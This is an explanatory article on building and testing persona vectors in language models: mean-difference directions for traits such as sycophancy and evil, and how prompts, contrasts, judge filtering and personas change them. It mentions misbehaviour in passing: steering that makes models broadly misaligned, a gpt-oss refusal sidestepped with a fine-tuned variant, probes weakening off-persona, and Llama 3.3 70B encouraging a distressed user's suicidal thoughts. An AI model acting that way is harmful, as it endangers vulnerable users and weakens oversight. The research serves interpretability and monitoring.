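# How layer, token position, elicitation prompts and sample size change an averaged trait direction

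## What an averaged trait direction is and how it is made

A trait direction is a vector that represents a behavioural trait, such as sycophancy or malice, inside a large language model. Researchers make one by averaging the model's internal activations on text that shows the trait and subtracting the average on text that does not. Many papers call this vector a persona vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes tends to bring out the trait, and subtracting it tends to suppress the trait. Projecting the activations onto the vector gives a score for the trait. These methods don't change the model's weights, but they require access to its internals, so outside researchers work with open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen.

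### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of a few dozen layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Each part computes an output and adds it to the vector already there. Leaving out a normalisation step, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the rule as:

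h′ = h + attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running sum is called the residual stream. It has one vector for every token at every layer, so a 200-token answer from a 28-layer model produces 5,600 vectors. Representing the answer with a single activation vector requires choosing which of these to use and how to combine them.

Because every layer adds to the same sum, the vector for a single token contains much more than the trait. Izawa and colleagues note that earlier work has found factual knowledge, representations of space and time, and truthfulness, among other things, mixed together there. Averaging and subtracting are meant to separate the trait from the rest.

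### The formula and its origin

At layer l, the trait direction is

v(l) = mean of h(l, x) over the trait-showing examples − mean of h(l, x) over the contrasting examples

where h(l, x) is a single vector that summarises example x at that layer. In the now standard version it is the response average, the mean of the residual stream over all tokens of the model's answer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, apply exactly this formula to 53 traits. The subtraction happens separately at each layer, and the vectors for layers 10 and 20 of the same model can point in quite different directions.

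The method descends from contrastive activation addition, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). An earlier technique, Activation Addition, took the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts, but it did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs, each built from a multiple-choice question. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter of the other answer. The researchers read the residual stream at that letter and averaged the differences within pairs.

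The two sides of this contrast are identical up to the last token, so the text they share drops out of the subtraction. The difference still includes the effect of the answer letter, because activations on these datasets always separate by "A" versus "B", whatever the question is about. Averaging removes this effect only if the trait-showing answer is A about as often as it is B.

Steering worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting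 it. Making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, which partly explains why the method spread.

### The standard pipeline

Answer letters capture little of a trait like flattery, which shows in how a model writes. In 2025 Chen and colleagues described a pipeline that uses freely written answers instead, and they called the directions it produces persona vectors. Several groups have since rebuilt the pipeline, and they describe the same main steps.

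Making a trait direction begins with a description of the trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, Izawa and colleagues describe a model that puts the user's satisfaction first, praises and agrees, and shifts its views towards the user's even when this makes it less accurate. A language model can write most of the remaining material from such a description. *PERSONA* (2026) fully automates this step, generating the contrasting prompts, the questions and the scoring rubric.

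The next step is to prepare five pairs of elicitation prompts. These are usually system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to show the reverse. In one sycophancy pair from Izawa and colleagues, the first prompt begins "Emphasize praise and agreement in your responses", while the second asks for balance and allows respectful disagreement. They also add an opening to each prompt, which tells the model that it is a sycophancy assistant in the trait-showing prompts and a helpful assistant in the contrasting ones.

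The model then answers 20 extraction questions under each of the ten prompts. The questions allow answers that show the trait but don't require them. For malice, several studies use the question of what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Five prompts times 20 questions gives 100 answers on each side, or 200 in all.

Some of those answers will not show the intended trait. For example, a model told to be malicious may refuse or barely comply. A judge model therefore scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and kept only answers that scored at least 50 on both.

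For each surviving answer, the researcher runs the prompt and answer through the model, records the residual stream at every token of the answer, and takes the mean over those tokens. The researcher then averages these means across answers, so a 50-token answer counts as much as a 500-token one. *SYNC* (2026) gives the usual reason for summarising the whole answer, which is that a persona belongs to the response as a whole and no single token carries it. It adds that two responses to the same prompt, summarised this way, differ only in how they express the persona, so subtracting one from the other cancels the rest.

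That last claim is an idealisation. A cruel answer to the wallet question also recommends a different action from a kind one, uses different words and may differ in length. These differences cancel only if they vary from question to question. Anything that reliably accompanies the trait, such as short sentences in rude answers, stays in the average and becomes part of the direction.

Finally, the researcher subtracts one group mean from the other at every layer. *BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as one candidate vector per layer, from which the user still has to pick.

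The numbers in this recipe are conventions, and some studies use different ones. To make vectors for 275 characters, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. Their judge sorted answers by whether the model was fully, somewhat or not at all in role, and they made a vector wherever at least ten answers fell into one of the first two classes. Studies also differ in what they contrast a trait with. Wu and Henriksson use its opposite, such as polite for impolite, whereas Pai and colleagues use baseline answers that merely lack the persona. These subtractions measure slightly different things, because rude answers are further from polite ones than from ordinary ones.

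The recipe fails when one group of answers is empty. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refuses to write trait-showing answers when the word "evil" appears in the system prompt, so Zeng and colleagues had none to average and could not make a direction the usual way. They instead extracted the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model and applied it to the original, where it brought out the trait. In this case, at least, the usual method failed more because the model refused to produce examples than because there was no direction to find.

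### Why take the mean?

One could also get a vector from two groups of activations by training a classifier to tell them apart and using its weights, or by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. The argument for using the mean is based on a short result in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025).

Suppose each contrasting activation h⁻ has a trait-showing partner h⁺, and one wants a single vector v which, added to every h⁻, lands as close as possible to its partner. Write d for the difference h⁺ − h⁻. The average squared miss is the mean of |d − v|², which expands to

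mean of |d|² − 2 v · (mean of d) + |v|²

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = mean of d. No other single shift does better.

In a toy model whose residual stream has only two numbers, suppose the trait-showing answer to the first question has activation (4, 1) and the contrasting answer has (1, 0). For the second question, they are (2, 1) and (1, 0). The group means are (3, 1) and (1, 0), so the trait direction is (2, 1). The paired differences are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the direction differs from each by one unit, for an average squared error of 1. Using the first difference alone would match the first question exactly but differ from the second by two units, for an average squared error of 2. No choice of v gives a smaller average squared error than the mean difference, and the error that remains is the spread of the differences around that mean.

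The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means however the answers are paired, so the result also holds when the judge has broken up some pairs. Broken pairs can still distort the direction, however. If the surviving sycophantic answers are mostly about politics and the contrasting ones mostly about cooking, the direction will point partly from cooking to politics.

The same reasoning counts against PCA, because the direction of greatest variance may not be the direction of the shift. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance and so no first principal component. Im and Li compared the methods at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, and the mean difference did best on all seven. For corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was about 86% with the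 mean difference, 79% with the classifier and 64% with PCA. On open-ended questions, the mean difference did best on only four behaviours and the classifier on the other three.

The theorem is about average distances between activations and does not directly predict what the model will write. When Im and Li looked only at test questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the mean difference often lowered the probability of that answer, by about 34 percentage points for refusal. This makes sense because the mean difference is the shift that, on average, best moves contrasting examples onto trait-showing ones, so it pushes examples that are already there too far.

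### Steering, projection and monitoring

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

h(steered) = h + α v

The number α is the coefficient. In the toy model, steering an activation of (2, 2) with a coefficient of 0.5 adds half of (2, 1), which is (1, 0.5), and gives (3, 2.5). A negative coefficient would move the activation the other way. A coefficient of 1 moves the contrasting mean, (1, 0), to the trait-showing mean, (3, 1), so the average gap between the two groups is a natural unit for the coefficient. Wu and Henriksson, and Pai and colleagues, use a coefficient of 2, which moves the activations by twice that gap.

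This reading works only if the vector keeps its original length. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) scale the direction to length 1 and then multiply it by the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so their coefficient is a fraction of that average length. They needed this because they compared snapshots of a model from many points in its training, over which the scale of the residual stream changes a lot. Interpreting a coefficient therefore requires knowing how the vector was scaled. In the toy model the direction has length √5, about 2.24, so a coefficient of 0.5 moves an activation more than twice as far with the raw vector as with a length-1 version.

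Even under one convention, equal coefficients do not produce equal effects. Wu and Henriksson steered several models towards seven traits, using raw vectors and a coefficient of 2, and had another model grade the steered models' short school answers from 0 to 1. The average change in grade was 0.172 for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and 0.021 for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Steering too strongly makes text incoherent, and ordinary benchmarks can miss this. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within half a percent for nearly all traits at strengths where the model's free writing was already incoherent. This is why the judge scores coherence separately.

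The same direction can measure a trait without altering anything. The projection of an activation is how far it reaches along the direction:

p = (h · v) / |v|

For the activation (2, 2) and the direction (2, 1), the dot product is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6, and dividing by the direction's length, √5, gives a projection of about 2.68. This number is only informative when compared with the projections of the two means, which are 3.13 for the trait-showing answers and 0.89 for the contrasting ones. The activation is much closer to the trait-showing mean. Steering with a coefficient of 0.5 raises its projection to 3.80, above that mean.

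Monitoring means using such projections to detect a trait, or to predict it before the model has written anything. Lu and colleagues built a direction that runs from the average of their characters to the model's ordinary assistant manner and projected each turn of long conversations onto it. In one conversation, between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the projection moved away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A third use is to rank training data by a trait to find the examples likely to instil it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does this in the simplest case with a dot product between the direction and each example's activation.

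Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree in angle, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Its value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The toy direction (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with (1, 1) and of 0 with (−1, 2). Large cosines arise by chance much less often in high dimensions than in two. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.5, a 60-degree angle, is far more agreement than chance would give.

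### What the pipeline leaves open

The formula leaves four choices open: which prompts to use to elicit the trait, how many examples to include in each mean, which tokens to average over, and which layer to take the activations from. The recipe of five prompt pairs, 20 questions and whole-answer averages is one way to make the first three choices. It produces a candidate vector at every layer but doesn't select one.

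Each choice may change the vector, what the vector can do, or both. Cosine similarity shows how far the vector's direction has changed, but finding out whether its effects have changed takes a steering or monitoring test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a direction for evil from OLMo-3-7B, an open model that had not yet had chat training, in three ways: from descriptions of a character, from dialogue and from stories. The three directions had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet steering with them raised the judge's evil score by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points from a baseline of 1.6, averaged over three kinds of test prompt. The kind of evil also differed, which the average score doesn't show. Steering with the dialogue direction produced more harm done in the name of ideals and very little sadism.

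Directions can also be moderately similar and still have no effect on behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports on attempts to steer models towards written reasoning that reflects what drove their answers. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions made from different kinds of cue had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them did not change behaviour. Those cosines are somewhat hard to interpret because they compare vectors from different layers, but a cleaner comparison probably would not have revealed that the vectors had no effect.

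## Choosing the prompts that elicit the trait

The elicitation prompts determine which two sets of text the researcher compares, and so which consistent differences between them, wanted or not, end up in the trait direction.

### What subtraction removes and what it keeps

Suppose an answer's activation is the sum of three parts: q from the question, t from the trait, and s from everything else the elicitation prompt changes, such as tone, length and role-play. With + for the trait-showing answers and − for the contrasting ones, the direction is

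v = (mean t⁺ − mean t⁻) + (mean s⁺ − mean s⁻)

The question part cancels because both groups answer the same questions. The second bracket cancels only if the two groups match, on average, in everything except the trait. Real activations are not exact sums of these parts, but the formula shows why collecting more answers from the same prompts does not remove the unwanted second bracket. More answers only make the estimates of both brackets more precise.

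In a simplified residual stream with two numbers, the first tracks rudeness and the second tracks length. If rude answers average (5, 2) and polite ones average (1, 6), the direction is (4, −4), and steering with it makes the model's answers shorter as much as ruder. Its cosine with a pure rudeness direction, (1, 0), is only 0.71. Adding an equal number of long rude answers at (5, 10) moves the rude mean to (5, 6) and the direction to (4, 0). The new answers help because they give the rude and polite sets the same average length, even though they are no ruder than the old ones.

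*AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds directions that swap one word for another, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between two sets of prompts. Natural-looking prompts can differ in several of these at once. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and a text to a friend about the quarter. The answers will differ in formality, but also in medium, reader and very likely length. The truthfulness pair asks for an accurate summary of an event and for invented details, so it contrasts reporting with making things up on request, which isn't quite the same as lying.

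Sometimes a direction captures an unwanted difference between the examples instead of the trait. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, success nearly always means writing the label "contradiction" and failure means writing "entailment". A direction made from successes and failures is therefore roughly the difference between the two labels, and steering with it may just override the label without improving the reasoning. Using PCA in place of the mean difference did not help, and accuracy on entailment items fell to 44.2%. Because the problem is in the examples, computing the vector from them in a different way won't remove it.

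One remedy is to make the two sides more alike. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept, so the sentences in a pair differ only in their last word. This works for concepts that a single word can name, but sycophancy shows in whole answers, which will always differ in many words. For behaviours, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a looser version with about 50 pairs. In each pair, a shared template presents the same prompt with the behaviour either expressed or suppressed. The researchers read the activation at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything that could differ.

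In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) uses the same answers in both conditions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generates each answer once under a neutral system prompt, then processes it twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the same speaker as careful. Since the answer tokens are the same, the difference in their activations comes only from the description of the speaker. In the standard pipeline, the two groups of answers differ in both the instructions that precede them and their content, so the direction mixes the effects of the two.

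Nadaf extracted four directions from each of four unrelated subject areas, one of them code. The resulting sets overlapped by 0.51, against less than 0.001 by chance. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers broadly misaligned, so a difference in framing alone can yield directions that strongly affect behaviour. The shared persona directions still contained some writing style. They overlapped by 0.18 with style directions that Nadaf built in the same way, against about 0.002 by chance. Because the answers are held fixed, the model never writes as the reckless speaker during extraction, so the average leaves out whatever changes inside the model when it composes reckless text.

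Role-play is harder to hold constant, because elicitation prompts usually work by asking for it. Izawa and colleagues, for example, use "sycophancy assistant" and "helpful assistant" openings, and only the first asks the model to be something other than what it already is. Part of the resulting direction may therefore represent role-play in general rather than sycophancy. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, which runs from role-played characters to the model's ordinary manner, can help check for this. They compared it with 240 trait directions in Qwen 3 32B. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" pointed away from it. The "dramatic" direction may point away because dramatic people are unlike assistants, or because its prompts produced more acting. Cosine similarity with the axis doesn't show which explanation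 is right, but a large cosine is a reason to reread the model's answers.

A steering test can also expose leftover differences. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* applies two checks before accepting a set of test prompts. Steering a behaviour must change the judge's score for that behaviour, and the change must be at least 1.5 times the largest side effect on any other behaviour. An "evil" direction that mostly made the model rude would fail the second check if rudeness were among the behaviours scored.

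### An opposite or a neutral contrast

The contrasting prompts can ask for the reverse of the trait or for nothing in particular. Let T be the mean activation of the trait-showing answers, O the mean of ordinary answers and P the mean of answers that show the opposite trait. An opposite contrast gives

T − P = (T − O) + (O − P)

which is the neutral contrast plus a second step, from the opposite trait to ordinary behaviour. If ordinary answers lie on the straight line between the two extremes, both contrasts give the same direction and differ only in length. Otherwise the directions diverge.

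An opposite contrast cancels whatever the two extremes share. Suppose ordinary answers sit at (0, 0), rude ones at (3, 1) and elaborately polite ones at (−3, 1), where the first number measures rudeness and the second measures how theatrical the writing is. The neutral contrast, rude minus ordinary, gives (3, 1), which includes some theatricality. The opposite contrast, rude minus polite, gives (6, 0), because both extremes are equally theatrical. But anything peculiar to the opposite trait also enters the direction. If the polite answers apologised constantly, steering towards rudeness would also steer away from apologies, which ordinary answers might rarely contain.

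For some traits, a model's neutral answers differ little from answers written to show the trait. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering adds no more than 10 points. By this definition, 24 of their 53 traits were natural in Qwen3-8B, including all nine that concern carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. Because this model's ordinary answers are already resourceful, subtracting them from answers written under an instruction to be resourceful would give a short vector, made up largely of noise and the effects of the instruction itself. For natural traits, the researcher therefore has to prompt the model for answers that lack the trait.

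Published studies use both kinds of contrast. As mentioned, Wu and Henriksson use opposites, while Pai and colleagues use plain baseline answers. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) also uses a neutral contrast, subtracting persona-free examples from examples of the persona to be suppressed. This suits the researchers' aim, which is to return the model to normal rather than give it the reverse persona. The Assistant Axis also contrasts the ordinary model with other characters, using so many that their individual peculiarities largely average out.

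The same choice of baseline arises in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), which strengthens system prompts by comparing the model's scores for the next token rather than its activations. The baseline is the default system prompt, but the user can replace it with a prompt describing a behaviour to avoid, such as being overly helpful. The calculation stays the same, but it then moves the model further from that behaviour instead of from its usual behaviour.

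A study's labels do not always make clear which contrast it used. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) makes a direction for altruism from a model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, given after five altruistic and five "non-altruistic" instructions. A non-altruistic answer could be selfish or just indifferent to other people, and the two would give different directions. A reader can tell which contrast was used only by checking the instructions and the answers they produced.

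For monitoring, the choice of contrast affects what a middling score means. Ordinary behaviour scores near the bottom of the scale if the direction was built against ordinary answers, but somewhere in between if it was built against the opposite trait. In the second case, the score also changes when the model moves from ordinary to extreme politeness, which someone watching for rudeness may not care about.

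### Three ways to elicit "evil"

In the "evil" experiment mentioned earlier, Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the form of the elicitation but kept the trait, model and formula the same. OLMo-3-7B does not reliably follow system prompts without chat training, so they had to embed the trait in text for the model to continue, which can be done in several ways.

For the first direction, the prompt described a character named Alex as either intent on causing harm or strongly ethical, and then began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". For the second, the prompt contained short sample conversations in which Alex gave malicious or decent advice, then a new conversation that stopped just before Alex's reply. For the third, the prompt contained sample stories and a neutral scenario for the model to continue as a story. Two to five sample stories worked better than one.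 The researchers tried this only for the evil trait, because writing and editing the extra prompts took people a lot of work.

They then steered the model with each direction on new prompts of all three forms, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the continuations. They also made a pooled direction by combining the surviving answers from all three forms before averaging. The table gives the average gain in the evil score, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average coherence of the steered text. Without steering, the evil scores were between 1.3 and 1.9.

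| Direction made from | Gain on descriptions | Gain on dialogues | Gain on stories | Average gain | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 12.2 | 71.6 |
| All three pooled | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 64.4 |

The average gains are the ones the paper reports. Simple averages across the three tests are slightly higher for the first three rows, at 13.1, 10.4 and 13.0.

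Every direction raised the score on every kind of test, though one of the twelve gains, from the dialogue direction on stories, was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The size of the gain depended more on the form of the test than on the form used for extraction. The three separate directions produced average gains of about 22 points on dialogues and 5 on stories, a much larger gap than any between the directions. Only the description direction did best on the form it was extracted from. The story direction beat the dialogue direction on dialogues, and the description direction beat the story direction on stories.

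These similar gains came from vectors whose pairwise cosines were all below 0.5. More than one vector can push a model towards the same behaviour, but some of the disagreement may be noise. The judge's filter kept 72% of the answer pairs generated with descriptions, 28% with stories and 14% with dialogues. If each form started from the paper's usual 100 pairs, the dialogue direction is an average over about 14 pairs. Random error in two averages lowers the cosine between them even when the underlying directions are the same, so the true angles could be somewhat smaller. The small number of pairs might also explain the dialogue direction's weaker steering.

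The pass rates also affect the pooled direction. If each type of prompt started with the same number of pairs, about 63% of the pooled answers would come from descriptions and only 12% from dialogues. To weight the types equally, a researcher could scale the three vectors to the same length and then average them. The uneven pooling gave the largest gain on stories, but its average gain was unremarkable.

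The description direction produced the largest average gain but also the least coherent text, at 56.0. The story direction scored only 0.6 points lower on evil, and its text scored 71.6 for coherence. The researchers added all the directions at the same length, so the difference comes from where they point. If the researchers had adjusted the coefficient for each direction to compare them at equal coherence, the story direction might well have ranked first.

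Steering also worked unevenly, which the averages don't show. For the description direction on description tests, the mean gain was 11.2 and the standard deviation 26.5. Scores start near zero and can't go below it, so a spread this wide means that many answers barely changed while some became very evil. It also makes small differences between averages hard to interpret, and the reported significance tests compare steered with unsteered text, not one direction with another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports both the average effect and the share of test examples that steering moves the wrong way. That share would be useful here too, because two sets of prompts with the same average gain could differ in how often steering fails.

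The directions also elicited different kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the steered texts by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm in the name of ideals, and harm for pleasure. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every direction. The description direction produced more harm in response to a wounded ego, and the dialogue direction produced the idealism and near-absence of sadism described earlier. Human checks mostly supported the sorting, but they covered few examples. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled only four of seven cases of idealism, and the checks included only two cases of wounded ego.

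A repetition on Apertus-8B, another open model, confirmed some of these results. The cosines were again below 0.5, and all three directions again steered all three kinds of test, with average effects of 18.4 for the description direction, 12.2 for dialogue, 18.5 for story and 17.8 for the pooled direction. But on Apertus each direction was the strongest, or nearly the strongest, on its own form. On dialogues, the dialogue direction scored 18.6, against 14.5 for the description direction and 11.1 for the story direction. The types of evil also changed, with sadism more pronounced under the dialogue direction, the reverse of the result on OLMo. So the form of the prompts seems to affect which version of a trait they elicit, but the result from one model doesn't predict which version another model will produce.

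How a model portrays the trait also affects the direction, because the model writes the examples. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well language models play villains and found that some portray villainy as plain aggression. In one scene with two manipulative characters, Claude Opus 4.1 had them snarl and shove, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. A judge that rates only how evil an answer is could score both highly, but averaging answers like the first would produce a direction that reflects anger much more than cunning.

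### Which model writes the prompts

Researchers often have a language model write the elicitation prompts. *PERSONA* tests how much it matters which model writes them. Four models each wrote contrasting system prompts for the Big Five personality traits, and the researchers used each set to make directions for Llama 3 8B. They then steered Llama with those directions and scored it on PersonalityBench, a test of how well answers express a given personality.

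| Model that wrote the prompts | Mean PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

The paper concludes that the method is robust to the choice of writer, because even the smallest one beat the other methods that need no training. A plain personality prompt scored 8.39, and the older Activation Addition method scored 8.20. But the scores are bunched near the top, and the loss from using a weaker writer looks larger when measured against the plain prompt. The method beat the plain prompt by 1.21 points with Claude's prompts and by 0.54 with the smallest Qwen's, so using the weakest writer lost more than half of the benefit. Scores rose with each step up in the writer's ability, so the differences are less likely to be due to chance.

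The test measured only the scores, so it doesn't show whether the weaker prompts produced directions that pointed elsewhere or that pointed the same way but more weakly. A larger coefficient would easily fix the second problem. The first might arise if, for example, a small model wrote five nearly identical prompts, because averaging them wouldn't remove the peculiarities of their shared wording. Five different instructions remove more of these peculiarities than five paraphrases of one sentence.

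A researcher can look for a bad prompt pair before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes the cosine between each paired difference and the final direction. A low average means the differences point in inconsistent directions. Grouping the cosines by prompt pair would show whether one pair is out of line with the other four. Unlike the final direction, the cosines depend on how the answers are paired, so each difference should come from two answers to the same question.

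### Filtering the answers

A model may not show a trait even when a prompt asks for it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes earlier evidence that steering success depends more on the source examples than on the model. It hypothesizes that a direction works only when those examples express the concept cleanly enough for the two groups to separate. Judge filtering is meant to produce this separation by discarding answers that don't fall on the intended side.

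How much harm the discarded answers would have done depends on what they contain. Suppose a fraction r of the answers in the trait-showing group do not show the trait. If they look just like the contrasting answers, whose mean is N, the difference becomes

v = (1 − r)(T − N)

where T is the mean of the answers that do show the trait. The direction is shorter but points the same way, and a larger coefficient makes up for it. If instead those answers are refusals with a mean of their own, R, then

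v = (1 − r)(T − N) + r(R − N)

and the direction turns towards refusing. With 40% refusals, steering towards evil would also push the model to decline requests. Incoherent answers have the same effect, with nonsense in place of refusals, which is why the judge scores coherence as well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found this filter crucial for snapshots from early in training, when the model could barely write.

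Their thresholds were 50 out of 100 for both trait and coherence. A high threshold gives cleaner examples but fewer of them, and possibly less varied ones. If a model shows malice only when the question is about revenge, the filter will keep mostly answers about revenge. If one member of a pair fails, discarding both keeps the questions balanced between the two groups, but it can't restore the missing topics.

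A direction can be strong even when few answers pass the filter. The share of answers that passed generally rose during OLMo's training, but directions from snapshots with low pass rates sometimes steered as strongly as those from later snapshots. Passing the filter requires the model to write a coherent answer that shows the trait when asked, which is a different ability from responding to a vector.

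Because the judge decides which answers count, the direction might depend on the judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash while keeping the prompts, thresholds, layer and coefficient fixed. For all four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), the two judges produced nearly the same direction, with cosines of about 0.93 or higher. For evil, the cosine was 0.994 with descriptions, 0.983 with stories and 0.928 with dialogues. Dialogues had the fewest answers left after filtering, so each disagreement between the judges would have had more weight there. Most answers are probably clear enough that any competent judge would score them on the same side of 50, and moving a few borderline answers hardly changes the mean.

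Changing the judge affected the evaluation more than the vectors. With DeepSeek both filtering and scoring, the unsteered model averaged 1.8 for evil. Steering raised this to 15.9 with the description direction, 21.0 with the dialogue direction and 15.3 with the story direction. All three directions still worked, and the paper describes the pattern as the same. But the dialogue direction, which came last under GPT-4.1-mini, came first under DeepSeek, mostly because DeepSeek gave the dialogues steered with it an average of 47.8. This reversal most likely reflects how the two judges score, since the vectors had barely changed. Researchers therefore need more than one judge to claim that one style of elicitation steers better than another, even where one judge is enough to find the direction.

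Human ratings don't show which judge is right. Two people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired an answer that the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. This agreement shows that the judge can tell clear cases apart, but reveals little about how well it scores answers near the threshold of 50, or whether a steered text should get 30 or 60.

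Filtering can't help when the model refuses to write any trait-showing answers, as gpt-oss-20b did for "evil", because the trait-showing group is then empty. Without a filter, the calculation would still have given a result, but r in the equation above would equal 1 and the result would be R − N, a direction for refusing. Someone who steered with it could easily conclude that the model has no representation of evil.

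An empty group therefore reflects what the model will write, and a study should report the group as empty instead of giving the trait a steering score of zero. Zeng and colleagues call such cases "intractable", but they also use the label for traits that are weak in the unsteered model and hardly grow under steering. The two situations call for different conclusions, because a direction was made and tested only in the second. Zeng and colleagues count six intractable cases among their 106 combinations of trait and model, mostly failings of clinicians and traits close to causing harm.

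Partial refusal is easier to overlook. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests for malice, the code still averages the remaining ten answers without an error. Those ten may be the mildest answers, or they may come from questions where malice and ordinary self-interest look alike. Reporting how many answers remain on each side, and which questions they came from, would reveal this.

### Extracting a direction from a model that is already playing a persona

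Researchers normally use elicitation prompts on a model in its default assistant role, but people often give models other roles, such as a fictional character or a stern tutor. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether a direction extracted in the default role still fits when the model takes on another. The researchers gave the model a persona through its prompt and then extracted trait directions again under that persona.

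The same trait, for example assertiveness, gave materially different directions under different personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. Where directions differed, steering with them produced different behaviour, and probes (detectors that read a trait from the activations) differed in how well they worked. The paper warns that probes and steering vectors may get worse as a model moves away from its assistant persona. This is a problem for monitoring, which is most needed when a model has drifted out of its usual role.

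Other evidence suggests that at least some directions carry over. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, and found a direction that followed the model's preferences as they changed across a range of prompts and situations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that in the default assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but when the model plays an evil persona, it becomes high for phishing. The direction therefore measures the preferences of the current persona.

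The two findings are compatible. Even though re-extraction shows that the best direction for a trait changes with the persona, a direction from one persona can still work well enough in another, as the preference result shows. The "evil" directions from OLMo also showed that vectors more than 60 degrees apart can push behaviour the same way. Gilg and colleagues used a different method, training their direction to predict choices. Their direction concerns how much the model favours a task, which the model may represent more uniformly than a manner such as assertiveness.

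Steering that works under a bare prompt can fail under a detailed one, and the risk seems particularly high when the prompt already sets a persona. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had a model choose between extraverted and introverted statements while adding multiples of an extraversion direction. Without a persona, the best direction moved the choices smoothly from one extreme to the other. When the system prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength tested, and the answers stayed in character. The directions came from regression rather than subtracting means, and the test used forced choices rather than free writing, so the result may not apply to every trait direction.

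If a model will run with a fixed persona, it is safer to include that persona's system prompt on both sides of the contrast. The prompt's constant effect then cancels in the subtraction, while any change it makes to how the model represents the trait stays in the direction.

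## Choosing how many prompts, questions and answers to average

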